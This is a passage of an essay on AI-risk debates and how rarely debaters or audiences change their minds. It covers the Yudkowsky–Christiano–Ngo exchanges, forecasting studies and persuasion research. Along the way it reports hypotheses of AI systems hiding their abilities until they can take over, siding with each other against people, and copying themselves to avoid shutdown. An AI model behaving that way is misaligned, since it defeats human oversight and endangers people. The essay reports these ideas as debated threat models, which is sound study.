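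Hanson, LeCun and Narayanan also hoped that AIs or their institutions would keep other AIs in check. Yudkowsky in 2008 and Cotra in 2025 both answered that the AIs might side with each other against people. Of the invented skeptics, Trapaucius comes closest to sharing the opponents' hope, because he believes some filter keeps the galaxy safe. Alfonso couldn't have raised the idea, because nothing in a dialogue about rockets corresponds to one AI policing another.

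## Whether the debaters changed their minds

Invented characters such as OpenPhil and Simplicia concede points, but only real opponents have views of their own to give up. After an argument, real opponents may change their conclusion, or keep it but discover that they had misunderstood what the other person believes. They may also find a crux, so that both sides know what to look for even if nobody has changed their mind yet.

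### Ngo, Shah and Yudkowsky after the debate

In March 2022 Filan asked Ngo whether arguing with Yudkowsky had changed his mind. Ngo said that while explaining his hopes for AI governance, he had noticed how little detail they contained, and had since started working on a research agenda to supply it. He still thought governments might slow down the most dangerous work, and compared the necessary measures to the global monitoring of uranium enrichment.

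Ngo had also come to think that he had underestimated how much Yudkowsky's beliefs rest on a few deep abstractions that fit together. He and Shah had once tried hard to find the precise argument behind Yudkowsky's remarks about utility functions, and failed. Ngo now thought that no such argument existed, and that Yudkowsky was using utility functions to point towards a future theory of intelligence that nobody can yet state. This reading is generous to Yudkowsky, but it gives other people even less to check.

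Ngo told Filan that he and Yudkowsky agreed much more than their log suggests. An AI that makes plans treats most things as means to its goal, and its makers want it to make an exception for people. Ngo accepted that this exception becomes harder to maintain as AI grows more capable. But he doubted that it would already fail in systems somewhat better than humans, and he hoped such systems would surpass people at research before they surpassed them at seeking power. He compared reasoning from the limit of intelligence to designing a train by asking what happens near the speed of light. He had started by asking why a useful AI should be dangerous at all, so the remaining disagreement was much narrower.

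At MIRI's public question session on 2 March 2022, Shah described a similar narrowing. He hoped that researchers would find a cheap way to align AI, that almost everyone would use it, and that regulators would catch the rest. He expected Yudkowsky to say that this would be a pivotal act, but that nobody would find such a method in time. So with Yudkowsky, Shah discussed whether a cheap method was possible and didn't argue about the term "pivotal act".

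Yudkowsky conceded particular points in the logs but didn't change his conclusion. When a student at the session asked him how to make a difference, he said he had no advice because it wasn't clear to him what would. In June he published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which gives reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, and the book he wrote with Soares in 2025 reaches the same conclusion.

### Christiano's agreements and disagreements

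Christiano answered the list that month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which has 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. The agreements may have surprised readers who knew him as the defender of gradual progress. He thought there was a good chance that powerful AI would deliberately and permanently take control from humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup. Once AI had a large impact, he expected it to transform the world beyond recognition within years, perhaps within months.

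He wrote that he and Yudkowsky had discussed sudden jumps in ability before, and that he still thought Yudkowsky was "probably wrong and clearly overconfident" about them. He did add an answer to Yudkowsky's suggestion that an AI might hide its abilities until it could take over. He argued that developers keep training AIs to do impressive things, so training should weed out any AI that holds back. By the time an AI can design nanomachines, people should have seen other AIs do things only slightly less impressive.

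Christiano mentioned two changes in his own views and attributed both to events. In 2019 he had given even odds that humanity would rise to a new challenge with very high stakes, but the COVID pandemic had lowered his confidence. Five years of progress in language models had also persuaded him that AI trained to imitate human thought might be good enough to compete with other kinds. He now put the chance of this at about 50%, while Yudkowsky was fairly confident that it wouldn't work.

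Christiano also doubted that Yudkowsky could pass an ideological Turing test, which means describing an opponent's views so well that readers can't tell the description from the opponent's own. Yudkowsky's wrong guesses about what Christiano would predict support this doubt. In a comment, Ngo agreed with much of the post. He wrote that Yudkowsky would not have found his own main ideas so hard to explain if he understood them well enough to justify his confidence. Ngo had asked Yudkowsky to keep explaining during the debate, and nine months later he treated Yudkowsky's failure to explain the ideas as a reason to doubt him.

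Christiano made the clearest retraction in the discussion. He had written that AIs would make human alignment researchers obsolete well before they needed a superhuman understanding of the world. A reader who agreed with nearly everything else questioned this minor point, and Christiano replied that the claim was wrong and crossed it out.

Christiano may since have changed his mind about a more important question, how sudden takeoff will be. In a 2026 discussion, someone who had just talked to him reported that he now gave only a 40% chance of gradual takeoff, by his own test of world output. In 2021 he had put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third. This account is second-hand and doesn't include his reasons. He may expect more sudden progress in AI, or he may only expect the economy to be slow to use it.

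### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more structured debate in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Open Philanthropy funded the project, and its staff suggested many of the concerned participants.

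The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined such a catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or annual world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. The skeptics began by reading Karnofsky's essays on AI. Participants then argued on a private forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, in which each had to summarise the other's view before suggesting cruxes. Half the skeptics spent at least 80 hours on the project, while the median for the concerned group was 31 hours.

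| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Even this small movement had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one mentioned learning something about the subject itself, namely how often other species had died out after humans arrived. Five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing mistake.

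The two groups understood each other fairly well. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written. The concerned participants knew, for example, that skeptics thought killing every last person would be very hard. That difficulty explains only part of the gap between their forecasts, because the concerned group still gave a median probability of 32% that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, while the skeptics gave 1%.

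### Which questions explained the gap

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and everyone made quick forecasts on 33 of them. A good crux had to be something that people would know by 2030 and that would change a forecast substantially on average. If *U* is the catastrophe and *C* is the event in question, a consistent forecaster's probabilities must satisfy

*P*(*U*) = *P*(*C*) × *P*(*U* | *C*) + *P*(not *C*) × *P*(*U* | not *C*).

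Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a concerned person who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of a reassuring event. If the event happens, the forecast falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the forecast rises to 29.7%. The average, weighted by probability, is still 25%. The formula also limits how far skeptics can expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%.

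One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Skeptics would worry more if a group found this, and concerned participants would worry less if none did. Yet learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. AI's effect on the economy in the next few years, which Christiano and Yudkowsky had discussed at length, was not a strong crux for either group.

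The groups disagreed much less about the distant future. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The word "skeptic" is slightly misleading, because many of them expected AI to become extremely powerful, and some thought even a 1% risk of catastrophe was far too high.

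The institute had seen the same result in a 2022 tournament, where specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side persuaded the other much. The strongest believers in AI risk also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of that risk. People can evidently know an opponent's arguments without knowing how little weight the opponent gives them.

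### A forecaster who moved too easily

Some debaters change their minds more easily. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues with Abram Demski, a fellow researcher on AI risk, about whether AGI is likely within ten years. Benson-Tilsen thought too many people were betting on this. By his account, Demski gave about a 50% chance that AI would be improving itself rapidly and without limit by 2029. Demski admitted that his forecast depended heavily on whom he talked to. His median for superintelligence was decades away after he talked to Benson-Tilsen and less than ten years away after he talked to Kokotajlo. He agreed to the exchange partly to find out whether he could defend his view or would change it again.

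Benson-Tilsen said he had repeatedly failed to get people who expected AGI soon to explain their reasoning, so he wrote it out for them. In his version, they argue that because AI keeps succeeding at new tasks, current research will soon produce AI that can handle truly novel ones. He noticed that this argument needs a further premise and suggested several, but he didn't know which one his opponents held.

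Demski argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped just as AI reached human ability. He rated GPT-1's writing at about elementary-school level, GPT-4's at undergraduate level and that of Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 Anthropic model, at graduate level. Benson-Tilsen answered that models learn mostly from what people have written, which is a good reason for progress to stop at human level. Demski agreed that this invalidated his argument, at least as he had written it.

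Demski did not change his forecast, because he had another reason for it. AI companies had already got past two such limits. When people rate a model's answers, the model can learn to write better than the raters, up to the best answer they can recognise. When a computer can check the answers, the model can learn from its own successful attempts without a human judge. Demski also granted that models were bad at novel problems and needed far more data than people do. But researchers had trained small models to the level of GPT-2 on roughly as much language as a child encounters, so he did not think models would always need so much data.

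Demski gave up an argument but kept his conclusion, which is reasonable if the conclusion has other support. An invented skeptic who made these concessions would seem to have lost. It is harder to defend his earlier forecasts, which swung between decades and years depending on whom he had last spoken to. The swings show how much conversation can change a forecast, but they are little evidence of which speaker was right. He gave better reasons for his recent move towards short timelines, including OpenAI's release of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering.

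### Why so few people moved

Lack of time doesn't convincingly explain the forecasting study's result. Participants spent 25 to 100 hours on the project, and the skeptics, who spent the most, hardly changed their minds. More time might still help if it brings new evidence, as it did for Christiano and for the three people who responded to the political reaction to GPT-4. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. It happened in 2025, which gave both groups new evidence to consider.

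Public commitment probably mattered more in the 2021 conversations than in the forecasting study. Yudkowsky had argued for his position under his own name for many years, and his institute was publishing the logs. But Christiano revised his Olympiad forecast in public and later admitted that he had lost the bet. The participants in the forecasting study didn't change their minds, even though they appeared under aliases and could have done so without embarrassment.

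They may still have cared what their own side thought. For each group, one of the most informative cruxes was whether its members' peers would change their forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people trust their peers to react to real evidence. But when a reader of Christiano's post revealed a private list of very similar disagreements, Yudkowsky asked "Why privately?!" and wondered whether people had been afraid to disagree until Christiano did. If so, some people who seemed to change their minds had only become more willing to say what they already thought.

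Christiano and Ngo thought Yudkowsky's arguments were too weak for his conclusions. Christiano compared the disagreement to one between two mathematicians with opposite hunches about a theorem, who have to settle it with a proof however good their intuitions are. He thought Yudkowsky should similarly produce either careful arguments or successful predictions. This explains why Yudkowsky failed to persuade them, but not why the concerned forecasters found similar arguments convincing when the skeptics did not.

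Differences in background belief explain that better. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people can't disagree about a probability if they began with the same beliefs and each knows the other's estimate. But *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of identical starting beliefs is doubtful in practice.

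Without that assumption, even strong evidence may not bring people's estimates closer together. Suppose both groups see evidence that is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. By Bayes's rule, a skeptic at 0.1% should move to about 1%, and a concerned person at 25% should move to about 77%. Both have updated correctly, but they are further apart in percentage points than before.

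The researchers had also chosen participants because they disagreed strongly, which favours people who already know the usual arguments and have rejected them. Karger and colleagues suggest another cause, that people may look for evidence that confirms what they already think when nobody will find out for decades who was right.

Scholars in other fields seem to change their minds more often when they test a disagreement together. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group said their studies had shown when each side's theory held. The AI forecasters had no experiment to run on their main question, so they could only agree on what to watch for.

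## Which form persuades readers and audiences

Nobody seems to have given similar groups of readers an invented dialogue about AI risk and a real transcript to see which changed more minds. There also seems to be no experiment that compares discussing AI risk with reading about it. A researcher could fairly easily test the two kinds of text with the design used in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). Participants in that study answer questions about AI, read a packet of text that either does or doesn't describe AI in human terms, and answer again. The new test could use *The Rocket Alignment Problem* and an equally long piece of the Ngo log. The two texts would have to make the same arguments, or nobody could tell whether the form had made the difference.

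The available evidence is indirect and mostly concerns persuasion. Writers may also want to inform readers about what each side believes, or help them judge who is right. Persuasion can conflict with these aims, because a text can persuade people of something false.

### Mentioning an objection or refuting it

Persuasion researchers call a message two-sided if it includes opposing arguments as well as its own. In a 1999 meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, O'Keefe found that the effect of including opposing arguments depends on whether the message refutes them. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) gives the figures. Messages that refuted opposing arguments were more persuasive than messages that ignored them (a correlation of 0.08 across 42 studies). Messages that mentioned opposing arguments without refuting them were less persuasive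 than messages that ignored them (−0.05 across 65 studies).

Both effects are small. Suppose equal numbers of people read each version of a message, and half of all the readers end up persuaded. A correlation of *r* then corresponds to success rates of

0.5 + *r*/2 and 0.5 − *r*/2.

Refuting the other side would persuade 54% of readers, compared with 46% for ignoring it. Mentioning the other side without answering it would persuade 47.5%, compared with 52.5% for ignoring it.

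O'Keefe found no significant advantage for refuting objections in advertising, though there were few studies. On other topics, presumably including AI risk, refutation also made the writer more credible. Readers' education and earlier opinions made little difference. *Testing a Model of Message Sidedness* reports an experiment with 17 messages in which refutation again did best and mentioning objections without answering them did worst.

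Beth answers most of what Alfonso says, so Yudkowsky probably gained a little by including Alfonso. The studies compared answering objections with ignoring them, so they don't show that a real opponent would have helped Yudkowsky less. But debates with real opponents often leave an objection unresolved. Ngo never got an answer that satisfied him when he asked for advance predictions, and readers of the log see his objection more or less unrefuted. That may make the log less persuasive for Yudkowsky's side but more useful to someone who wants to judge the dispute.

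According to *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, people who think harder about a message respond more strongly to the quality of its arguments. An author who makes the skeptic foolish therefore risks losing the trust of attentive readers, who may notice that Trapaucius has missed the best objection even if casual readers don't. This is an extrapolation, because the experimenters varied the quality of the writer's own arguments, not the quality of the objections the writer answered.

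Messages were also slightly more persuasive when they stated their conclusion outright (a correlation of about 0.10 across 17 studies) and when they spelled out their supporting arguments (0.14 across 18 studies). A single author can easily do both. In the first MIRI log, neither Ngo nor Yudkowsky began by setting out his position.

All these advantages are modest. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 such choices, including whether to tell a story and whether to mention the other side. The average differences were small, and writers couldn't count on them even in specified circumstances. Inventing the skeptic is therefore unlikely to have a large effect by itself.

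### Experiments with the case for AI risk

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested written arguments on people who work in AI. Of 1,090 people invited by email, 111 took part, and each read one of four texts, assigned at random. Three were an excerpt in which Stuart Russell summarises the fears about alignment, Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, and a passage from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a vivid scenario in the near future. The fourth, used as a comparison, was a *Wired* article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements, including one on whether people can always turn off a badly behaved AI.

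Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but Field found no significant effect and no significant difference between the texts. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Participants found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. One complained of a reading, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Barnett and colleagues later made a similar criticism of parables.

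An audience at Harvard changed its views more. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke there for about 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, then talked with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's views. Kestin had collected counterarguments from colleagues and from people in AI safety, and put them to Soares. The event fell between the two forms of debate, because Soares had to answer objections he hadn't written, but Kestin was raising other people's objections and not necessarily defending a view of his own.

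About 180 people attended, and 89 could be matched across both surveys. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, assuming companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which was only one step up among the seven ranges the survey offered. Using the midpoint of each range, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people gave the same answer as before, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one.

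People who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates most: nine of the 15 raised them and none lowered them. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Field's participants also worked in AI and hardly changed their views. People who already know a subject may therefore be harder to persuade about it, although ten people are too few to establish this.

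Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, which had no comparison group. Attendees had chosen to come, and may have felt some pressure to agree with him afterwards. Another 40 people filled in only the first survey, and they would include anyone who left early because the talk annoyed them.

The share of people who felt very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%, and newcomers gained the most confidence. Kestin and Soares suggest that people felt they understood the question better. They may have, but a newcomer who has listened to one advocate for an hour may not know which objections were left out.

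### Picking up what the opponent says

Only a real debate tests how well someone can respond to the unexpected. In *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (2016), Zhang, Kumar and colleagues looked for signs of this skill in 108 US public debates from 2006 to 2015, on subjects from foreign policy to organic food. Two teams argued over a motion, the audience voted before and after, and the team whose share of the vote rose more won.

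Zhang and colleagues looked for words that one team introduced during the open discussion and the other team then used at least twice. Each debate had about ten such words, and winning teams picked up more of their opponents' words than losing teams did. Three people checked a sample of 50. They judged that the second team was challenging the point in 26 cases and supporting it in 7. The method is crude, since in 13 cases the word didn't mark a genuine point of discussion.

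A computer model that used these and similar word counts picked the winner 63% to 65% of the time, compared with 60% for a model based on laughter and applause and about 50% for guessing. Taking up opponents' points may help debaters win, but debaters with the better case may also find it easier to take up those points.

If engagement does help, Robin Hanson had an advantage when he debated Yudkowsky in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. They debated whether the first group to reach an intelligence explosion would quickly control much more of the world than the first farmers or industrialists had. A listener who commented on *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* noticed that Hanson often summarised Yudkowsky's last argument, fairly as far as the listener could tell, before saying why it didn't convince him. Yudkowsky seemed to answer without doing this. The listener found Hanson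 hugely more effective, but admitted to having had less sympathy for Yudkowsky's view from the start.

At the Munk Debate of June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. Mitchell said that a superintelligent AI would obviously not misinterpret people's goals. A commenter on von Wendt's account of the debate, *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), thought Bengio and Tegmark had missed an opportunity to reply that the AI might understand those goals perfectly and not care about them.

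Von Wendt sided with Bengio and Tegmark and thought their arguments were much stronger, but he suspected that the audience found their opponents' points more familiar, such as that people have always feared new technology. He also noticed that LeCun thought superintelligence was possible and people would control it, while Mitchell thought it wasn't possible in the foreseeable future. He guessed that this disagreement helped their side because it made LeCun look like a moderate. Few authors would think of making the skeptical side stronger by giving it two incompatible positions.

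### Why the audience votes are weak evidence

Before the Munk Debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. Afterwards the figures were 64% and 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the swing as three points and names LeCun and Mitchell as the winners. In a later notice, Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, which doesn't follow. If a share *a* of the audience stopped supporting the motion and a share *b* started to, the result shows only that

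*a* − *b* = 0.03.

The share who changed sides is *a* + *b*. It could be as low as 3%, if nobody switched to supporting the motion, or as high as 69%, if all of the motion's opponents switched to supporting it and 36% of the audience switched to opposing it. Before the debate, 92% said they were willing to change their minds, but the totals don't show how many did.

The swing also doesn't show that LeCun and Mitchell argued better. If 9% of the people on each side changed their vote at random, the motion would lose about six points from its 67% and gain about three from the other 33%, ending at 64%. The side that starts with more supporters has more votes to lose, which may be one reason why contrarians usually "win" such debates, as Hanson (2011) remarked in *Debating Yudkowsky* after his own victory.

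Hanson reported that Yudkowsky led the vote 45 to 40 before their debate and trailed 32 to 33 afterwards. He didn't say whether these were people or percentages, but both men lost votes, and Hanson won by losing fewer. If they were people, 20 fewer voted for either man the second time, while the lead changed by only six, as one reader pointed out. Thirteen of Yudkowsky's supporters and seven of Hanson's could have gone home early without anyone changing sides. If they were percentages, the share that backed neither man rose from 15% to 35%, and the debate may mainly have made people less sure.

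The Munk vote has a similar problem, because the voting system broke down at the end, the organisers asked people to vote by email, and von Wendt couldn't find out how many did. Results also depend on who votes. Vice's *How to Turn People Cynical About Artificial Intelligence* describes a debate on whether to doubt the promises people make for AI. At the end, 59% of the live audience supported the motion and 30% opposed it, but in an online poll 60% of 144 voters opposed it.

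Kestin and Soares avoided some of these problems by matching each person's two answers. For stronger evidence, organisers would also need to survey similar people who hadn't attended and ask everyone again some months later.

### The argument over Mr. Humman

Some of Yudkowsky's own admirers doubt that his fiction persuades anyone. In Yudkowsky's *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025), a small-town chess player called Mr. Humman believes that nobody in the "top tier", where he places himself, is really better than anyone else there. He gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting International Master. Tessa, a young woman he meets at the grocery, tells him that he would need a rating of 2330 for that, because such a master has at least 2400. In the Elo system, a player rated *d* points below an opponent can expect a score of

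1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)),

and a gap of 70 points gives 0.40. Humman loses, blames luck and suggests that he and the master play as a team. Later he tells Tessa that no machine could be better than a human at everything, and tiny flying robots kill them both.

Several readers who agreed with Yudkowsky thought the story would convince nobody else. One doubted that anyone who disagreed with him would come away with a good impression of him or his views. Another expected people who shared any of Humman's beliefs to take offence and close the page before they reached the counterarguments. The forum lists the reading time as 42 minutes, and one reader thought hardly anyone would finish the story unless they already understood the argument.

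Others defended the story. One liked the second half best because it gives short answers to objections people really make. Another had tried to explain the danger to a colleague who builds software with language models, and the colleague replied that he would just pull the plug. Someone else identified with Humman's values, found the story helpful and wouldn't have shortened it.

These comments are weak evidence either way, because most of the doubters already agreed with Yudkowsky and were guessing how others would react. One of them later acknowledged this difficulty and wondered whether such stories worked well and annoyed only people who already knew the argument.

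One reader gave a seven-minute speech about AI risk at a public-speaking club, relying mainly on examples of AI systems misbehaving. The speaker also compared facing a superintelligence to playing chess against a grandmaster, so that the audience would feel how helpless they might be. The audience was skeptical at first but, as far as the speaker could tell, less so by the end. Yudkowsky had told Horgan that he writes fiction to convey experience, and the chess comparison seems to have done the same in much less than 42 minutes.

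Readers also learned something from the comments that wasn't in the story. Tessa explains skill by saying that a stronger player usually finds better moves. One reader objected that Humman could have asked what "better" means, since a move might work against one style of play and fail against another, as in rock-paper-scissors. Others answered that chess is a finite game, so with perfect play every position is a win, a draw or a loss. A move that turns a win into a draw is therefore worse, whatever the opponent's style.

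The reader who raised the objection also cited DeepMind research suggesting that differences of style matter less as players approach perfect play. Humman, Yudkowsky's invented skeptic, was therefore wrong about the best players but partly right about ordinary ones. Someone disputed even this, replying that two players picked at random usually differ so much in skill that style hardly matters. Humman had not raised any of these points with Tessa.

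### How the 2021 logs reached their readers

The 2021 logs contain many such exchanges, but probably few people have read them all. Reading the whole series at 240 words a minute would take nearly 14 hours. One reader of the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky said it took at least 20 hours, and doubted that a 90-minute live debate on such a difficult idea was much use.

Rafael Harth, who had read the third log, asked other readers to rate their views on takeoff before and after reading it, from 1 (full agreement with Christiano) to 9 (full agreement with Yudkowsky). Among 35 people, the median moved from 5 to 7 and the mean from 5.2 to 6.1. Harth had posted the survey underneath the log, so most people were presumably rating their earlier views from memory. One reader wasn't surprised that people moved toward Yudkowsky, because he had made many arguments while Christiano was mostly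 trying to describe the two men's views precisely enough to find a bet.

Astral Codex Ten reports a similar shift among forecasters on Metaculus. After the debate, they gave Christiano's prediction about world output a 69% chance, about four points lower than before. Scott Alexander took this to mean that Yudkowsky had won some people over, though most still agreed with Christiano. Other news could also have moved the forecast.

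Readers reacted differently to the same log. One reader's opinion hadn't changed, because they found the log too confusing to say how the two men's views differed. Another said it had given them a much better sense of Yudkowsky's perspective. A third thought a careful reader might move towards Yudkowsky on particular arguments but away from him overall, having expected better arguments from him.

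That last response is a sensible way to use a recorded exchange. Yudkowsky himself had the chance to answer Christiano, so a missing answer is at least some evidence that he didn't have a good one. When an answer is missing from an invented dialogue, the author may not have thought of the question.

Many people probably know Yudkowsky's disputes with Ngo, Cotra and Christiano mainly through Alexander's summaries of each. Alexander found the live chat with Christiano "kind of disappointing", because both men were on their best behaviour and therefore boring. His own version is much easier to follow. To explain how steady progress can look sudden, he imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely.

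Alexander made the debate clearer partly by rearranging it. He says he will summarise the scattered posts and chats "as if it all happened at once". In his account, Christiano answers Yudkowsky's chimpanzee example with a passage from Christiano's 2018 essay, but the essay came first, and Yudkowsky had been commenting on it.

Alexander also guesses what the two men would have said next. He suggests that Christiano would answer an argument about self-improvement by saying that AI will gradually take over more of the research. He then thinks of two replies for Yudkowsky and rejects both. For a few paragraphs, his summary of a recorded exchange becomes an invented dialogue between two real people. He makes clear that he is guessing, but someone who has read only the summary could easily remember Alexander's argument as Christiano's.
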